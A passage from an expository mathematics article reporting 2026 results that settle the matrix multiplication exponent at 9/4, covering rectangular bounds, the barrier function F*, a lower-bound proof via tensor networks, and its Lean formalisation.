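If some pᵢ is 0, its term in B vanishes, and the step holds for the same reason as in the square case. Step 1 sets the numbers of copies so that both contributions in step 4 have the same factor xⱼxₖ. When the lengths are equal, there are two copies of each product and S = 3, so the proof reduces to the square proof.

To bound a particular shape, one chooses the x's to match it. With x = (ab, bc, ca), the left side of the constraint becomes 4abc(a·p₂ + b·p₃ + c·p₁), and dividing by 4abc gives the second line of the formula. The first line comes from x = (a+b, b, a), which gives

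a(a+b)·p₂ + b(a+b)·p₃ + ab·p₁ ≤ (a + b)².

If c(a + b) ≤ ab, the left side is at least (a + b) times the quantity to be maximised, so that quantity is at most a + b.

The first line covers a range of shapes because the feasible region has a corner at (p₁,p₂,p₃) = (0,1,1). One of the flattening ranks has these exponents, and its value at the matrix product is the number of entries in the largest matrix. Small changes in the shape leave the maximum at this corner. Once c exceeds the threshold, the maximum moves onto the curved part of the boundary, and the bound rises above a + b.

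Uznański's own proof also compares ordinary and exchanged products, but follows their values as the second polynomial becomes very long. After the same change of power, the two curves approach straight lines with equal slopes, and tripling limits how far the lines can lie above the origin. Combining these limits for all three legs gives a constraint on angles:

arccos √p₁ + arccos √p₂ + arccos √p₃ ≥ 90°.

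At p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 3/4, each angle is 30° and the constraint holds with equality. The point (1/4, 1, 1), which the square bound could not rule out, has angles of 60°, 0° and 0°, so it violates the constraint. For every shape, a classical trigonometric inequality then gives the same bound as the quadratic constraints.

A third derivation, in *Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors via Completely Positive Bounds*, treats matrix multiplication as a triangle, with one matrix at each corner and one of the three dimensions on each edge. Applying the paper's bound for general graphs to this triangle gives the rectangular bound over every field.

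### An inner dimension of √n

For the shape (1,½,1), the right choice is x = (2,1,1). Step 1 then uses eight polynomial products: four with inputs of lengths 2n and n, and four with two inputs of length n. Evaluation limits G to a constant times n⁸, while the lower bound grows like n^(2(p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₃)). Therefore p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₃ ≤ 4, and halving both sides gives

p₂ + p₃ + p₁/2 ≤ 2.

So ω(1,½,1) = 2, and α is at least 1/2.

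Replacing n by n² turns this into a statement about multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix. The output has n⁴ entries, each a sum of n products, so the textbook method takes about n⁵ operations. Cutting the matrices into n-by-n blocks and using the 9/4 bound reduces this to about n^4.25. The rectangular bound gives n^(4+ε) for every ε above 0, so the average number of operations per output entry grows more slowly than any positive power of n, even though each entry depends on 2n input numbers.

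Earlier progress on α was slow. Coppersmith proved in 1982 that it is positive, and by 1997 he had shown that it exceeds 0.29462. According to *Dual matrix multiplication exponent*, Le Gall raised this to 0.30298 in 2012. A later refinement reached 0.31389. Vassilevska Williams, Xu and colleagues obtained 0.321334, the best value from the laser method, in *New Bounds for Matrix Multiplication* (2024). With that value, the inner dimension in the example above could be only about n^0.64 with the same number of operations.

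OpenAI's companion preprint had already reached 0.465 with polynomial products, in characteristic zero. It also showed that ω(1,0.709,1) is below 2.092, and the new formula lowers that bound to 2.0617.

The improvement extends to shapes with three different dimensions. Amanov and colleagues give the example ω(6,3,2) = 9, where the first matrix has n⁹ entries. For shapes (6,3,c), the laser method could reach an exponent of 9 only up to c of about 0.96, less than half the new limit of 2.

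A bound on α also implies a bound on ω, through the inequality ω + αω/2 ≤ 3. For α = 1/2, this gives only ω ≤ 2.4, which is weaker than the laser method's bound. So neither the square bound nor the bound on α implies the other, and the quadratic constraints are needed to get both.

### Shortest paths and sparse matrices

Uznański works out what the new exponents mean for several known algorithms. One of them, by Uri Zwick, finds the shortest paths between all pairs of vertices in a directed graph with n vertices and edges of equal length. Its running time is about n^(2+μ), where μ solves

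ω(1,μ,1) = 1 + 2μ.

Zwick's original time in 2002 was n^2.575, and Le Gall's rectangular bounds lowered it to n^2.5302 in 2012. With the new formula, both sides of the equation equal 2 at μ = 1/2, so the time becomes n^2.5. Faster rectangular multiplication cannot reduce this further, because ω(1,μ,1) is never below 2. Uznański lowers the time to n^2.4999 by combining the formula with an October 2026 result of Alman and Vassilevska Williams on (min,+)-products, which are matrix products with minimum in place of addition and addition in place of multiplication.

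The second example is the product of two n-by-n matrices with at most m nonzero entries each. An algorithm of Raphael Yuster and Zwick picks out the n^r inner indices that would cause the most work and handles them with a dense n-by-n^r times n^r-by-n product. It computes the remaining terms one by one, which takes at most about m²/n^r operations. For r = 1/2, the dense product now takes about n² operations. If m is at most n^1.25, the remaining terms also take at most about n² operations, so the whole computation takes about n².

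## Why the construction cannot go below 9/4

Three results limit constructions like this one. Irreversibility restricts what a single starting tensor can yield, but for polynomial products it still allows bounds down to 2. An operational barrier from October 2026 shows that no combination of the known steps gives a bound below 9/4. The lower bound of 24 November rules out an exponent below 9/4 for every arithmetic algorithm, including those not based on polynomials.

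### What one starting tensor can yield

The 2014 limits on the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor have a more general successor, which Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam proved for bounds derived from any fixed tensor S. It compares the asymptotic rank of S with its asymptotic subrank, the number of independent scalar multiplications per copy that one can get back out of a high power of S. The irreversibility of S is the ratio of their logarithms,

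irr(S) = log(asymptotic rank of S) / log(asymptotic subrank of S).

It is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if nothing is lost on the way from multiplications to S and back.

Every bound on ω obtained from S is at least 2·irr(S). To see why, suppose that the m-th power of S yields the product of two 2^n-by-2^n matrices. Comparing costs gives the bound

ω ≤ m·log₂(asymptotic rank of S) / n.

Strassen's scaling turns the matrix product into about 2^(2n) independent multiplications, so the m-th power of S yields at least that many. This means n is at most half of m·log₂(asymptotic subrank of S), and substituting that maximum for n shows that the bound is at least 2·irr(S).

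For polynomial products the loss is small. P_{a,a} costs 2a − 1 multiplications and gives back at least a of them. The same holds for each of its six versions, so Amanov and colleagues find that the barrier for the symmetrised tensor is at most

2·log(2a − 1) / log a.

At a = 1,000,000 this barrier is about 2.10, while the construction reaches only 2.2982 for polynomials of that length. As a grows, the factor of 2 between the number of multiplications used and the number obtained has less effect on the ratio of logarithms, and the barrier tends to 2. Any fixed tensor with irreversibility above 1 has a barrier above 2, but the construction can always use a longer polynomial. Irreversibility does not limit the rectangular bounds either.

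### The known steps as a formal system

The reason for stopping at 9/4 must therefore lie in the steps rather than in the tensor. Amanov and colleagues wrote the steps down as a formal system whose expressions combine polynomial products and their permuted versions by direct sums, tensor products and partial direct sums. The main conversions are evaluation, concavity, tripling and separation. Tripling turns a product of length 3b + a − 1 into three products of length b. Separation uses a factor P_{m,t} to make m summands independent and leaves ⟨1,1,t⟩.

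One can carry out conversions in sequence, side by side or nested, and permute the legs of both sides. Concavity and tripling can also act on some members of a partial direct sum and leave the others unchanged. The system also includes routine moves, such as dropping a summand, shortening a polynomial or merging r copies that share an input.

The theorem is that if these rules turn ⟨r⟩ into ⟨n,n,n⟩, then r ≥ n^(9/4). The proof uses a function F* that assigns a positive number to every expression. F* adds over direct sums, multiplies over tensor products and equals r at ⟨r⟩. No rule ever increases it, and its value at ⟨2,2,2⟩ is 2^(9/4). The barrier then takes one line:

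n^(9/4) = F*(⟨n,n,n⟩) ≤ F*(⟨r⟩) = r.

A derivation of this kind proves ω ≤ log r / log n, which is never below 9/4. A limit of such bounds can't be below 9/4 either. Asymptotic conversions don't help, because the 2^(o(N)) extra copies they allow at the N-th power don't change F* after we take the N-th root.

### How F* is built

For a ≤ b, the value at a polynomial product is

F*(P_{a,b}) = ((3a − 1)/2)^(1/4) · ((a + 2b − 1)/2)^(3/4),

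and permuting the legs does not change it. At a = 1 this is b^(3/4), so F*(⟨n,m,p⟩) = (nmp)^(3/4). For a partial direct sum, one raises the values of the summands to the power 4/3, adds them, and raises the total to the power 3/4.

Amanov and colleagues chose these formulas to make the inequalities in the upper-bound proof as tight as possible. The tightness is easiest to see in v(a,b) = F*(P_{a,b})^(4/3), which measures a polynomial product as a volume of matrix multiplication. For fixed a and b ≥ a,

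v(a,b) = ((3a − 1)/2)^(1/3) · (a + 2b − 1)/2,

which is a straight line in b. The four conversions then behave as follows:

- Concavity holds with equality along the straight line, and v bends downwards for b below a.
- Tripling also holds with equality for b ≥ a, because replacing b by 3b + a − 1 turns a + 2b − 1 into exactly three times itself.
- Evaluation requires F*(P_{a,b}) ≤ a + b − 1. By the inequality between weighted geometric and arithmetic means, F*(P_{a,b}) is at most ¾(a + b) − ½, which is small enough.
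- Separation requires t^(3/4)·(w₁ + … + w_m) to be at most F*(P_{m,t}) times the value of the partial direct sum, where the w's are the values of the summands. Hölder's inequality bounds w₁ + … + w_m by m^(1/4) times that value, and F*(P_{m,t}) is at least m^(1/4)·t^(3/4).

With a = 2, the volumes v(2,b) for b from 1 to 4 are 2, 3.39, 4.75 and 6.11. Concavity turns two copies of P_{2,2}, with total volume 6.79, into products with total volume 6.75. It turns two copies of P_{2,3} into products with exactly the same total volume, 9.50. Tripling turns P_{2,4}, with volume 6.11, into matrix products with total volume 6. One round of the chain described earlier used three copies of P_{2,2} to produce a volume of 10. Under F*, those three copies have a total volume of 10.18, so no other sequence of the known steps could produce much more from them.

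The remaining slack is in evaluation, because the product takes 2a − 1 multiplications, whereas F*(P_{a,a}) is (3a − 1)/2. This gap causes the slow approach to 9/4 described earlier.

F* belongs to a family of functions whose exponents may differ from leg to leg. Members of this family satisfy the quadratic constraints for rectangular products with equality, so the same argument shows that the known steps cannot improve the rectangular bound for any shape. Earlier proofs, which appeared in two GitHub repositories on 7 and 10 October, used a function similar to F* to show that the analysis is optimal for square matrices. The later theorem is stronger because it covers every combination of the steps and every shape.

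### What a new step would need

Adding a new conversion to the system can lower the bound only if F* is larger at the conversion's output than at its input. Many conversions don't meet this condition. For example, Strassen's scaling turns ⟨n,n,n⟩ into about 3n²/4 scalar multiplications, far fewer than n^(9/4). Concavity for unequal lengths and the longer alternating patterns don't meet it either, nor does Pass's packing, which combines concavity and tripling.

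This limit would not apply to a tripling step that fitted three products of length a into fewer than 4a − 1 coefficients. F* assigns a polynomial with 4a − 1 coefficients the same value as the three products, so it would assign a shorter polynomial a lower value than the products it yields. If the number of coefficients fell by a fixed fraction of a, the tangent argument for 9/4 would give a smaller exponent.

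The barrier alone does not rule out such a step. F* is a function of formal expressions, and actual tensors allow conversions that are not in the system. For example, the rules allow a function with exponent ½ on each of ⟨2,1,1⟩, ⟨1,2,1⟩ and ⟨1,1,2⟩. No spectral point has these exponents, because they would give ⟨2,2,2⟩ a value of 2^(3/2), and Strassen's scaling implies that the value is at least 4. Amanov and colleagues did not know in October whether F* agrees with a spectral point on polynomial and matrix products. If it does, then ω = 9/4.

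### The lower bound of 24 November

OpenAI's November paper proved the equality by another route. Besides ω = 9/4 over every field, it contains a bound for each matrix size. As Maier reports it, any formal arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n-by-n matrices, with n at least 2, needs at least

⌈n^(9/4) / 2⌉

multiplications or divisions.

These circuits follow the same rules as the programs in the Lean definition, including the requirement of exact identities, but they may also divide. The bound counts only nonlinear operations, not additions or multiplications by constants. It applies to any order of operations and any reuse of intermediate results. It does not apply to methods that work with the digits of the entries, because a circuit can only perform arithmetic on the entries themselves.

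The factor ½ fits a standard conversion, which turns a circuit with L multiplications and divisions into a method with at most 2L products. Each product multiplies a linear expression in the entries of A by a linear expression in the entries of B. No such method can use fewer than n^ω products, because applying it recursively, as in Strassen's algorithm, would then give an exponent below ω. With ω = 9/4, this gives 2L ≥ n^(9/4), so L ≥ ½n^(9/4).

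The bound n^(9/4)/2 is weak for small matrices. At n = 2 it gives a minimum of only three multiplications, although seven are necessary. Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², were constant multiples of n², so they could not raise the exponent above 2. However, n^(9/4)/2 exceeds Bläser's bound only when n is above 625. At n = 1,000, the two are about 2.8 million and 2.5 million.

### From fast multiplication to small networks

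The proof is by contradiction and uses tensor networks for a different problem, element distinctness, which is the problem of deciding whether all the words in a list are different. A tensor network consists of small tensors joined by wires, where each wire stands for an index that two tensors share and that is summed over. In these networks, each tensor has at most three wires, and each wire carries one bit.

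Maier outlines the argument as follows:

1. A sorting network, which compares words in a fixed pattern, supplies one network that tests a list for distinctness.
2. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to compress such a network, and then to compress the result again and again.
3. A separate theorem states that the cost per input bit cannot fall below a fixed power of the word length. This remains true when the network tests many lists at once and shares work between them.
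4. Enough rounds of compression would break that limit, so no such algorithm exists.

The theorem in the third step also implies a superlinear lower bound for ordinary Boolean circuits, where each gate combines two bits, according to comments by Or Zamir and Ryan Williams in New Scientist, cited in Go Check Yourself. For n input bits, the circuit needs more than a constant times n·(log n)^η gates for some η > 0, whose value the proof does not give. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, writes that earlier bounds for problems of this kind were only linear and that nobody at OpenAI had noticed the result. The claim about OpenAI is doubtful, since Go Check Yourself found the translation to Boolean circuits written out in the manuscript's Proposition 2.3. The manuscript does not formalise that translation, so Go Check Yourself proved in Lean that a circuit with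 n inputs and s gates becomes a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes.

### Why a tripod gives 9/4

The compression is based on a geometric picture that Zhou describes. Each of a tensor's three legs has a site in some space. If two legs share a two-valued index, the index has a weight equal to the distance between their sites. A two-valued index shared by all three legs has a separate weight.

Both kinds of index are familiar. In ⟨2,2,2⟩ there are three indices, and each belongs to two of the three matrices, so its price is the sum of the three distances. The tensor ⟨2⟩ has a single index common to all three legs. A spectral point must take the value 2 at ⟨2⟩, so one divides all prices by the price of this common index. Then

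log₂ φ(⟨2,2,2⟩) = (sum of the three distances) / (price of the common index).

In flat space the result is always 2. Zhou's formula for Euclidean prices assigns the common index half the perimeter of the triangle formed by the sites. Putting two of the sites at the same point gives one of the flattening ranks.

A tripod does better. It has three arms of length 1 that meet at a centre, with the sites at the tips. Any path between two tips passes through the centre, so each distance is 2 and the sum is 6. Half the perimeter is 3, but the common index costs only 8/3. The ratio is

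6 / (8/3) = 9/4.

The October inequalities cap this ratio at 9/4, so no other arrangement can beat the tripod.

Distances alone do not define a spectral point. The values must also extend to all tensors at once, so that no conversion increases the value. According to Zhou, OpenAI's manuscripts of 24 November do this both in Euclidean spaces and in spaces of nonpositive curvature, such as the tripod. Maier says that most of the 111 pages derive the compression from this picture.

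### Reactions and the formal proof

The equality surprised specialists more than the upper bound had. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post on his complexity theory blog, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the proof of any lower bound above 2 shocked him more than the fact that the answer is now known and rational. He had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Colleagues had often told him they were sure that ω = 2, but he had doubted it because he saw no strong argument either way.

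Besides the equality, the Lean proof covers exact exponents for rectangular shapes. It also proves the theorem on element distinctness, for which the paper cites two companion preprints. That part accounts for 309 of the 592 modules and about two thirds of the lines. The proof that two independent kernels accepted therefore includes both the compression argument and the limit on that argument.

### The spectral point behind the equality

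Since ω = 9/4, duality implies that some spectral point takes the value 2^(9/4) at ⟨2,2,2⟩. Strassen had conjectured that for a broad class of tensors, including this one, the asymptotic rank is no larger than the dimension of the longest leg. Zhou points out that ω = 9/4 refutes this conjecture, because the legs of ⟨2,2,2⟩ have dimension 4, which is less than 2^(9/4).

The quadratic constraints behind the rectangular bounds determine this spectral point's values on matrix products. If its exponents p₁, p₂ and p₃ add up to 9/4, the two sides of the constraint are equal at x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1. For the inequality to hold around that point, the two sides must also have equal slopes there, so each pair of exponents adds up to 3/2. All three exponents are then 3/4, as they are for F* and for the tripod, where each exponent is a distance of 2 divided by 8/3. The spectral point therefore agrees with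 F* on every matrix product.

Zhou also shows that the exponents spectral points can have are exactly the triples that satisfy the quadratic constraints and add up to at least 2. The inequalities found in October for the upper bound were therefore already complete for matrix multiplication.

This settles half of the question that Amanov and colleagues left open. The other half concerns the polynomial products, and neither the equality ω = 9/4 nor Zhou's description of the exponents settles it. For P_{2,2}, F* equals 2.5. Concavity and tripling imply that the geometric mean of the spectral point's values on the six versions is at least (10/3)^(3/4), about 2.47. Multiplying every coefficient of one polynomial by every coefficient of the other shows that each value is at most 2^(3/2), about 2.83. The value 2.5 satisfies both bounds, but so do many others. A proof that the spectral point agrees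 with F* on these products would show that no true degeneration between expressions built from them, known or unknown, can violate F*.
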